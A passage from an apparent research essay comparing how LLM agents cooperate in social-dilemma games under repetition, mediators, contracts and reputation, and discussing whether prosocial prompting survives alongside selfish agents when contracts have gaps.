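Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation, so theory alone wouldn't predict such large differences between these mechanisms. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each, and the models had to reach the cooperative one. Reputation worked worst, perhaps because the models read records badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

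Selection increased cooperation in *CoopEval* but removed most Collective users from the groups of 64. These results are compatible because the conditions differed. In *CoopEval*, repetition let players respond to a particular partner's defection, and mediators and contracts changed the payoff from defecting, so the models that cooperated well also earned more. The anonymous groups of 64 had no comparable mechanism. Most of the models' reasoning in *CoopEval* cited self-interest, so they did not need any concern for one another to cooperate.

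An institution doesn't necessarily protect a generous agent, though. Under contracts, Claude earned an average of 0.56, while Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. Claude's average rose to 0.80 after selection reduced the share of GPT-4o and Qwen, which sometimes defected.

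### Where the rules have gaps

Every action in *CoopEval* is visible to the mediator or the contract. The theorem on incomplete contracts applies when some actions are hidden, and Huang and colleagues argue that only concern for others can produce the best outcome in those situations. Their experiments support this for groups whose members all have the same orientation, since selfish pairs under enforced contracts often kept their effort low, while prosocial pairs almost never did.

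In a mixed pair, the selfish agent can use the same gap to exploit its partner's goodwill. In the scaled version of their extended prisoner's dilemma, two agents that cooperate with high effort get 16 points each. If a contract enforces cooperation but one agent puts in low effort, that agent gets 18 and its considerate partner gets 13. Users who copy whoever earns more would then drift towards low effort. The argument that rules need goodwill to fill their gaps seems right, but it doesn't explain how that goodwill would last.

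Conditional goodwill could last if agents can notice poor work that isn't provable under a contract, and respond to it in later dealings with the same partner. This would combine an incomplete contract with repetition, which worked well in pairs. The approach is less promising in large groups, or where agents often change partners, because the models used reputations poorly.

Alternatively, payoffs may not decide which agents people use. A developer could give every copy of a model the same orientation, through training or a default prompt, and users might keep it out of habit or because they approve of it. Willis and colleagues left habit and approval out of their simulation of 512 users, and they list developers' use of training and default prompts as future work. No published experiment appears to have placed agents with a graded prosocial prompt among selfish ones, under an institution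 with a known gap, and reported what each kind earned.
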